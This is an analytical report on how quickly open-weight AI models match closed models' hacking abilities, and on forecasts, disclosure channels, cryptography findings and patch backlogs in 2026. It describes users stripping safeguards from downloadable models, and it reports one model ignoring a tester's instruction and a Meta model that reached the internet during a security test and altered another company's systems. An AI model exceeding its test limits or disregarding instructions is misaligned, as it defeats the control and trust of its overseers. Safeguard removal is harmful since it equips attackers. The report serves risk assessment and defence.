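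A skilled programmer who knows no biology could retrain the model in a few days but would struggle to choose the training data. A trained biologist has the opposite problem, and may learn little from the restored model anyway. A well-organised group with money and a year to spend could hire both kinds of people. A state weapons programme has its own experts and could train its own model, so filtering is unlikely to delay it much.

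These differences last only while everyone has to restore the knowledge themselves. If one capable group posts its restored weights, a novice can download them the same day. Volunteers readily share this kind of work, and have posted thousands of models on Hugging Face with the refusals removed. Restoring hazardous biology would take more effort and carry more legal risk, so fewer people would probably do it, but a single public release would end the delay for everyone.

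## Detecting that a dangerous capability is coming

Defenders can prepare for a dangerous open-weight model only if they know roughly what it will be able to do and when. The simplest way to find out is to test closed models, because open-weight models have usually gained the same skills some months later. If a closed model first passes a test on date *C*, and open-weight models trail by *L* months, an open-weight model should pass it at about *C* + *L*. AISI describes those *L* months as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

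Testers may notice *C* late, and *L* is an average, so any single release can differ from it by months. Testers also have to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, because users of an open-weight successor can remove them. This is why UK AISI and CAISI disabled the safeguards on the US closed models they compared with Kimi K3.

### From a threat to a date

Testers start with a threat model, an account of who might do what with the AI. For example, a criminal might use it to build a web page that takes over the computer of anyone who visits. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking a dangerous ability into *precursory capabilities*, the simpler skills that it requires. They took the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers draw trees of the events that could lead to an accident. Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The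 thief needs to be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires good hand-eye coordination.

Pistillo and Stix, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, arrange the precursors in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk they consider unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They want developers to report each precursor when they first detect it, before releasing the model. Developers have often reported much later. OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-4o almost three months after releasing the model, a delay that would use up most of a four-month lag.

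For the malicious web page, ExploitBench nearly provides a ready-made set of zones. A model first has to reach the flawed code in Chrome's JavaScript engine and crash it, then read and write memory at will, then seize control of the program, and finally run any code it likes. Anthropic found that every language model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models had made any progress toward reading and writing memory at will. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Mythos Preview, which can build complete exploits, followed in April. Open-weight models then repeated the pattern. GLM-5.2, which did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, came out in June, and GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits in August. Both times, someone watching for the middle step would have had about two months' extra notice, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

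A good precursor has to be specific to the dangerous capability. Every coding assistant can read code, so that skill is no use as a warning. It's also hard to be sure that a skill is necessary. For example, an attacker who can't find flaws can start from ones that someone else has found. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 work from Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

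Next, testers choose a threshold. A low one gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. For hacking it should probably be quite low, because attackers can retry. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12 percent of Anthropic's ExploitBench runs. If attempts were independent, ten would produce at least one complete exploit 73 percent of the time. But some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, and retrying helps less on those than this figure suggests.

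### What testers saw in Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave only about 40 organisations access, under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Companies have commercial reasons to describe their products as dangerously powerful. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen wondered whether Anthropic was holding the model back because it lacked the computing power for a general release.

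Independent tests supported much of the claim. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Because nobody was defending the simulated network, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

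In June, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months) on its cyber index, which mostly measures how well a model builds exploits. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so the organisations may have searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives.

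Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that nobody could judge the showcased results without knowing how many false alarms the model had also produced. Cloudflare, which had access to the model, later reported few false alarms. The number also matters for early warning, because an attacker who has to sift through thousands of false leads still needs expertise.

For open-weight models, the warning was mainly about exploits. According to the start-up AISLE, some small open models could already recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But attackers who relied on downloaded models still couldn't reliably and cheaply turn such flaws into working attacks.

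### The forecasts and what followed

Several people guessed how long that would remain true. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China would have its own version in five or six months and that an open-source one would follow "within a year or two". Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, wrote that open-weight models usually catch up 6 to 18 months after a closed laboratory has a capability. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reported fears that they could catch up within six months. According to SC Media, Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models of this class within six to twelve months.

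| Forecast | What it covered | Implied date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner | A Chinese version | September or October 2026 |
| Lindner | An open-source version | by April 2027 or April 2028 |
| Lambert | An open-weight equivalent | October 2026 to October 2027 |
| Fears reported by CMS | An open-weight equivalent | by about October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Equivalents from many companies | October 2026 to April 2027 |

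Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos announcement. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, it built nearly as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". By this measure, most of the forecasts predicted too long a delay. Lindner expected the Chinese version and the open one to arrive separately, but GLM-5.3 was both. Lambert counts from when the capability existed inside the laboratory, some time before April, so the lower end of his range may have been about right.

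On broader tests, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview. The lag reported in Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026), counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Irregular's tests of multistage attacks also suggest that GLM-5.3 was behind. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent of its runs, while GLM-5.3 never completed ten of the thirteen scenarios, so its success rate was at most 23 percent if both models faced the same scenarios. Whether the forecasts were right therefore depends on what counts as matching Mythos Preview, which none of them specified.

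With AISI's lag figure for most of 2025, six to ten months, the simple *C* + *L* method would have pointed to October 2026 at the earliest. AISI's newer figure of four to seven months gives August to November, which fits what happened, but AISI only published it in July. A more cautious forecaster might have assumed that open-weight developers would stay on the pre-Mythos trend. Closed models would then have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November, and open-weight models between March and June 2027. That forecast would have been at least six months too late for building exploits.

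People who looked only at the open-weight models of the time did even worse. After testing GLM-5.2, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at generating exploits. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could not complete any exploits on ExploitBench. Both statements were accurate at the time but were out of date by the end of August.

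The newest preview is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), which describes a simulated network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Assuming a lag of four to seven months from the report, a downloadable model could do the same between April and July 2027, or somewhat sooner if the lag is counted from the models' release.

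### False alarms

False alarms erode trust, and Lambert suspected another one in the week of the Mythos announcement. People had called open-weight models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and both scares passed. He thought the new alarm repeated an old mistake by assuming that open models' lag behind closed ones would stay constant and by treating a worry about one skill as a case against open models in general.

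He also expected cost to keep most people from using the capability. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters, and estimated that running it would take around 100 H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day.

The main reply is that the evidence was much better this time. The fears about GPT-2 concerned what people might do with machine-written text, whereas AISI had watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated network. Lambert grants part of this. He calls the threat to digital infrastructure "far more tangible" than the earlier worries about GPT-4, and accepts that hacking might be the point at which releasing weights becomes morally grey.

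His cost argument has held up less well. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of his guess. Anthropic's testers got the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash to combine two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Kumari.

However, Lambert was also unsure how much harm would follow, and GLM-5.3 doesn't settle that. The prediction that a downloadable model would soon build exploits came true in August, but the damage attackers do with the model also depends on how fast people fix their software. A warning about one skill, tied to one test, is easier to check than a general alarm about open models, and it should damage trust less if it turns out to be wrong.

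Misleading scores can cause false alarms too. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code reproduced from memory, but Help Net Security reports that the model repeatedly output such code and used it to reach correct answers. ExploitBench consists of known flaws in public software, so memory may have helped there as well. But memory can't explain every result, because in one session with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer.

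### Missed alarms

Testers can miss a capability because they don't draw out a model's full abilities or because they test it too early. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview had failed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had later finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten, up from three. According to Epoch AI, some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had also relied on results from an early version.

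A test can also become too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of AISI's cyber suites, so the suite can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Raising the limit on how much text a model could produce per task would have made the problem worse.

Forecasts that extrapolate from past progress can also predict capabilities too late. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could handle was doubling every eight months. In February it revised that to 4.7 months, and by May the two new models had clearly beaten the revised trend. The November estimate implied that models would handle tasks four times as long in 16 months. The February estimate implied just over nine months, which was probably still too long.

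Further training is harder to guard against. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card attributes every gain to later training. In about two months, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. UK AISI and CAISI also measured 24 percent for GLM-5.2, so poor testing does not explain the low score. The tests measured the model Z.ai had published, but not how much better at hacking its base model could become with further training.

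Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, so the surprise was mostly in how well it could exploit them. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can confirm known flaws. GLM-5.2 had already scored 77.2 percent, so a tester watching only that benchmark would have seen a modest improvement. GLM-5.3 improved more on ExploitBench, although Mythos 5 was still well ahead with 78 percent.

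To catch this kind of jump, testers would have to train the model further on hacking tasks and measure how much it improved. That costs far more than running a benchmark, and another developer may still find a better training method. A cheaper precaution is to treat the release of any strong base model as a partial warning. Lambert had suspected in April that most of the necessary skill could come from training a model to be extremely good at coding, for which public data is plentiful.

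### Why biology gives less warning

A computer can check whether an exploit works, so testers can score hundreds of attempts on a benchmark like ExploitBench. Hacking also happens constantly, so people learn fairly quickly how attackers use a new tool. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, contrasts this with biology, where real cases of misuse are rare. That rarity means forecasters seldom find out whether a warning was right.

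Biology tests are easiest to run when they measure knowledge. By 2025, frontier models outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on one of the most extensive benchmarks. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, notes that the benchmark measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Pistillo and Stix would call such knowledge a precursor. A novice may lack several other precursors, including the practical skill to carry out an experiment.

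An uplift trial tests more directly whether a model helps novices by giving it to some and comparing their work with that of others who don't have it. These trials need many participants when success is rare. If 5 percent of unaided novices complete a difficult laboratory task and a model doubles that to 10 percent, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the model raised the success rate from 20 percent to 40 percent, about 80 in each group would be enough. Researchers would also have to use harmless tasks, and how well these stand in for dangerous ones would be open to dispute.

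Biological defences also need an earlier warning. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think a few weeks' head start may have been enough for companies that could quickly patch important software. Vaccines, stockpiles and systems for detecting new pathogens take much longer. If preparation takes *P* months and open-weight models trail closed ones by *L* months, the warning has to come *P* − *L* months before a closed model has the ability. In a hypothetical case with 24 months of preparation and a six-month lag, the warning would have to come 18 months before there was any model with that ability to test.

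Defenders would have to act on early signs of a dangerous capability, and the obvious signs are not very specific to danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that advanced hacking skills appeared when developers trained models to be software engineers. They expect models trained for biological research, a top goal of the leading AI laboratories, to become more useful for making weapons in the same way. If they are right, one early sign would be improvement in ordinary biology, which most people would welcome.

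## Getting the warning to people who can act on it

A laboratory test result serves as a warning only once it reaches people who can act on it, such as a water company or the maintainer of a widely used program. At the end of 2026, that depends mostly on what a few AI companies and government agencies decide to share, and with whom.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a US government office to collect and pass on reports of dual-use AI capabilities, which people could use to do serious harm but often also for defence. (Joe O'Brien, the first author, is not the O'Brien who led *Deep Ignorance*.) Under the plan, *finders* discover a capability, a *coordinator* receives and sorts the reports, and *defenders* respond.

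The law would require the five to ten companies with the most advanced models to report, and most reports would come from them. Outside evaluators, government testers and independent researchers could report too. The proposal sets no deadline, but it cites US rules for reporting cyberattacks, which give owners of critical infrastructure 72 hours and federal agencies one hour. Even 72 hours would be a very small part of a four-month lag.

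A report would identify the model and its developer, give the results of all tests for dual-use capabilities, describe current and planned safeguards, and state how much computing power the training took. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which are trade secrets that a spy might want to steal. But without these details, the coordinator would find it harder to estimate when an open-weight developer could match the capability. GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability came from further training on a base model that was already public, so computing power alone would have been a poor basis for that estimate.

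People who discover a danger in a model may have good reasons to keep quiet. Companies fear leaks and bad publicity, and a tester who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets could be breaking the law. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want legal protection for people who report dangers, including whistleblowers.

The coordinator would then rank the reports. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting the system that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, uses to sort software flaws by how urgently someone should respond, from "Track" to "Act". The rating depends on factors such as how much damage a flaw could do and how easily attackers could exploit it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that one person might take "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand, so the categories need rough numbers. For open weights, the coordinator should also estimate when the capability will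 become downloadable, because a moderate threat two months away may deserve attention before a worse one two years away.

Next, the coordinator would send each report to a working group of agencies, companies and outside experts. CISA would lead the group on hacking, the health department would lead the group on biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration would lead the group on nuclear weapons. Depending on the threat, a group might include cloud providers or companies that make synthetic DNA. The coordinator would handle dangers that no existing agency covers, such as models that act autonomously. If hundreds of lives were at risk, the President and the National Security Council would take over.

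O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary case. Partway through training, a company discovers that its model can break into critical infrastructure and tells the coordinator. CISA verifies the result while the company tightens its security. Agencies then work with the company to find flaws across several industries and get them fixed. A year later, a hostile state has a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

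That estimate of a year is only slightly optimistic, since the lag for hacking seems to be eight to eleven months, counted from the end of training. If the agencies were told only when the company released the model, they would have four to seven months.

The office would be cheap. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version written for Congress, estimates that 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for $8 million, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. It describes the office as a "fire alarm", better at catching sudden jumps than slow progress. Some experts interviewed for the longer report worried that many small improvements could add up to a crisis, and wanted closer monitoring eventually.

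### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

O'Brien and colleagues modelled their plan on the embargoes that security researchers use for software flaws. Researchers tell the vendor privately, sometimes through a coordinator, so that it can repair the flaw before the details become public. The plan copies the private report, the coordinator and the principle that defenders should hear before attackers do.

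However, no single vendor can patch a capability. If a researcher finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla can write one fix and send it to every user. A developer whose model learns to attack power grids can restrict that model but not the ones its competitors are training. The weaknesses such models could exploit are in thousands of systems that other people own. Many more people therefore need the warning, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

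Deciding when to end the secrecy is also harder for a capability than for a software flaw. A vendor can publish the details of a flaw once users have a fix, and the publicity then encourages people to install it. Defenders preparing for a capability may never finish their repairs, and their deadline is the day someone publishes the weights of an equivalent model, which the coordinator may not know in advance.

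Other developers who hear about a capability learn that it is achievable, even without technical details. O'Brien and colleagues write that defenders can respond in time only if malicious actors either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Once the weights are public, malicious actors can soon learn about the capability and get the model.

### What exists at the end of 2026

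In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind the US reporting rules that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to build on. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in October. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government could use this access to warn defenders up to a month earlier, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

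The framework also seems to exclude open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which were responding to officials who had suggested restricting Chinese open models. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models, but he thinks the campaign went too far by exempting them from review. His example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and he sees no reason why publishing them should excuse the model from the same testing.

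Reviewing open-weight models helps warn people because reviewers can measure what a model does without its safeguards. Defenders need to know this whether or not the safeguards work. A common objection is that reviewing the safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. That is a weaker reason to review open models, since a closed developer can monitor the fine-tuning it sells and stop it.

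The exclusion probably matters less for warning than it seems to, because most dangerous skills show up in closed models first. It matters more when an open-weight model improves suddenly. If officials had been given access to GLM-5.3 thirty days before its weights came out, they would have had it from 29 July, about two weeks before Z.ai announced the model. Only days after their own testers had found that Kimi K3 could not build complete exploits, they could have learned that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was building them.

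#### Government tests and public warnings

Government institutes test open-weight models, and anyone can read the results they publish. At launch, Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment four days before that date, but a weekend fell in between, so a company that read it immediately had only two working days to respond.

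The Decoder reported that the testers found Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits. Few others could have found this out, because access to the hosted model was still spotty, according to thezvi. But defenders can't count on even four days' warning, since CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out only after the weights did.

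Security agencies also issue general warnings. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). According to CyberScoop, they expected hacking abilities like those of the leading closed models to become broadly available within the year. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 67 days after the statement. The warning was public and broadly right, but too general to help a hospital decide which systems to repair first.

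The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, promises shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the text sets no deadlines. Incident alerts also arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted reports of capabilities so that defenders could prevent incidents. The alerts could still help if criminals misuse a closed model months before anyone can download an equivalent.

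| Channel | What prompts a warning | Who receives it | Are open-weight models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed clearinghouse | A report of a capability | Chosen agencies and companies | Yes, if someone reports them |
| US voluntary framework | A planned release | The US government | Apparently not |
| UK AISI and CAISI tests | The institutes' decision to publish | Everyone | Yes |
| Five Eyes statement | The agencies' own judgement | Everyone | In general terms |
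| Paris Call | A serious incident | Presumably the signatories | Unclear |

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The clearest recent example of a warning before a capability spreads comes from cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The newer US *post-quantum* standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and are not affected. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

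The US government heard first and advised the companies on what to disclose and when. At least one other large company, the internet security firm Cloudflare, also received a private briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something", but said he couldn't give all the details yet (LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*).

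The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA) called them a "significant threat" in guidance to agencies that work with national security systems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other US bodies said recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, but gave no specifics (CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). OpenAI and Anthropic published their own account two days later.

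The companies have not said which algorithms are weak, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before everyone else. The companies also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop similar attacks.

#### Which deadlines moved

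The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which governments and companies were already planning to do. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to switch several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027 and will switch critical systems sooner. The government deadlines in the table come from Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, CNA and NCSC.

| Who has to switch | Deadline before the announcements | Change announced by 5 December |
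|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Several years away | First half of 2027 |
| US national security systems, new purchases | 1 January 2027 | None |
| US federal government | 2030 | None |
| UK, highest-priority systems | Start of 2031 | None, but under review |
| UK, all systems | 2035 | None |

An executive order earlier in 2026 brought forward the US federal deadline, which had been 2035. The new findings may have influenced that decision, but nobody can check this while the discovery dates are secret. Whitehouse said the British timetable was enough to manage the risk, and that 70 percent of UK internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

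The government deadlines could still be too late. If open-weight models trail unreleased ones by eight to eleven months here too, a downloadable model could rediscover the weaknesses between August and November 2027, counting from the December announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic should have switched by then, but the US federal deadline is more than two years later. This estimate is rough because the lag was measured on hacking tests, not original mathematics. Turning a mathematical weakness into a practical attack may also take much more work. But if someone publishes the method, attackers may not need a capable model.

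The warning is already too late for some data. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Switching to new encryption in 2027 would not protect a medical record intercepted in 2025.

### Secrecy against reach

Anthropic handled another discovery differently. On 30 November it published a new approach, found by an unreleased version of Claude, to some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers could therefore assess the danger within days, Free Press Journal reported. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said an attack would need unrealistic amounts of computing power. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego warned that companies that stopped switching to the post-quantum standards would remain on older methods such as RSA, which quantum computers can break more easily.

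Because the findings were secret, outsiders had to guess what they affected. When someone asked Prince, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", which covers much of the cryptography in use (Gongora, in *Digital security*). Gongora, a researcher at De Montfort University, says organisations usually agree that they need to upgrade and then ask whether it can wait a few more years. It is hard to persuade them not to wait without saying what is wrong.

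Keeping the methods secret was probably still right. Publishing them could have helped attackers, and most defenders don't need them because the remedy is the same whichever older algorithm is weak. Few other warnings are so easy to act on without details. A power company that hears only that AI has become better at hacking doesn't know which equipment to replace. A company that makes DNA needs to know what its screening might miss, but that information could also help someone evade the screening.

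Secrecy also works only until someone else makes the discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, though not necessarily the same ones, so another laboratory could probably do it too. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies seem to be continuing, and they argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

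Private briefings tend to leave out smaller organisations, so the organisations that need the most time are likely to hear last. Cloudflare received a briefing, but a small hospital or the volunteers who maintain an open-source project probably did not. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), US officials say they are increasing contact with companies in finance, technology, communications, energy and healthcare, and want infrastructure providers to have the information they need. Chris Hickman, chief security officer of the security company Keyfactor, told Free Press Journal that organisations with few resources may struggle to move fast enough.

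### Whether Chinese developers can take part

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so they largely determine when a capability becomes downloadable. O'Brien and colleagues call China a priority for capability reporting, but their plan doesn't cover it. A US clearinghouse without Chinese members would have no formal way to ask Chinese companies what they are about to publish or to tell them which dangerous skills to test for. But telling them about a new capability could encourage them to build it.

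Distrust makes a shared clearinghouse unlikely for now. In September the NSA, FBI and CISA accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation" of US models, according to the NSA. Under the clearinghouse plan, CISA would lead the response to hacking threats, so a Chinese developer's report could go to one of the agencies that made the accusation.

MacCarthy is more hopeful. He points out that the US and China already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams, and he thinks they could also cooperate on narrow technical risks such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. He would require every model sold in the US, open or closed, to meet US safety rules. He argues that exempting open models removes a reason for China to cooperate. The pressure on a Chinese developer would depend on how much it earns from American customers.

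Developers can give useful warnings without an agreement between governments. Moonshot and Z.ai already hosted Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for up to two weeks before publishing the weights. If Chinese developers routinely extended that period to 30 days, foreign testers could measure the models' hacking skills and warn defenders without the developers sharing any secrets. However, a developer under commercial pressure could easily drop the practice.

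## What defenders can do with the time in software and in biology

Delay and early warning protect people only if defenders use the time to do things like repair software, stockpile respirators or practise running a waterworks by hand. In 2026 software makers used their extra months to find thousands of flaws, but repaired far fewer. In biology, much of the useful work takes longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models.

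*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such work *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm expected from an AI capability while taking its spread as given. The paper compares adaptation with climate policy, in which governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

Their framework follows a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Prevention and delay act on the first two links, and adaptation acts on the other three:

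- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or riskier. States might agree to track and prosecute people who attack power grids.
- **Defence** makes the attack less likely to succeed, for example because the grid operator has already repaired its software.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a successful attack. Hospitals keep backup generators, and engineers rehearse restarting the grid.

Remedies are especially useful when a warning is vague, because a generator works whichever flaw the attacker exploited.

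Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing the risk, choosing a response, carrying it out, and measuring whether it worked. They warn that people can understand a danger and still not act on it, as happened for decades with smoking.

### Giving defenders the model first

Project Glasswing was the largest attempt in 2026 to use a closed model's lead for defense. In April, Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the founding partners. By late May, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

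Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The founding partners had 143 days of access before GLM-5.3's weights came out, while the newcomers had at most 87.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February, vets people instead of choosing important software projects. Security professionals who verify their identity get models that refuse fewer security tasks. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its results are harder to count, since a bank that repairs its own network has little reason to announce it.

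A small hospital is unlikely to take part in either programme. It benefits when its suppliers fix their products, but only after it installs the updates.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge a security certificate and pass off a fake bank website as the real one. The maintainers had fixed the flaw by late May. But products that contain wolfSSL, such as routers, don't get the fix until their manufacturers release an update with the repaired version and their owners install it.

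Most flaws don't get nearly that far. Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of its work on open-source software, which is separate from the Glasswing partners' work on their own code.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
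| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first long wait is for confirmation. The outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws, and 94 percent of those were real. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the confirmed flaws. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates, but the company says many real ones are still unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity. To save time, it sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without independent review, leaving them more of the checking.

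Once a flaw is reported, maintainers still have to patch it. In May, Anthropic wrote that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and an average based only on finished repairs would leave out the rest. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Software patches are not catching up with the flaws that AI models report. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck recorded 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches in Anthropic's late-August figures. Over the next ten weeks or so, Claude models reported about 11,800 more possible flaws, and maintainers patched 208. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to patch the flaws already reported to them, even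 if Anthropic reported no more.

The true backlog of dangerous flaws is probably smaller. Anthropic misses some patches, and maintainers will reasonably decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing. Claude also seems to overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two categories, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. The number of repairs is uncertain too, because Garrity found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, less than half the number on its dashboard.

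### Why cheaper discovery doesn't mean faster repair

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain the backlog in terms of costs. AI has made it much cheaper to suspect a flaw, but someone still has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and ship it. In slightly simplified notation, the cost of each accepted repair is

(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *π*)

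where *G* is the cost of generating reports, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing patches and tests, and *T* of the maintainers' own review and release work. *N* is the number of reports and *π* is the share that turn out to be real.

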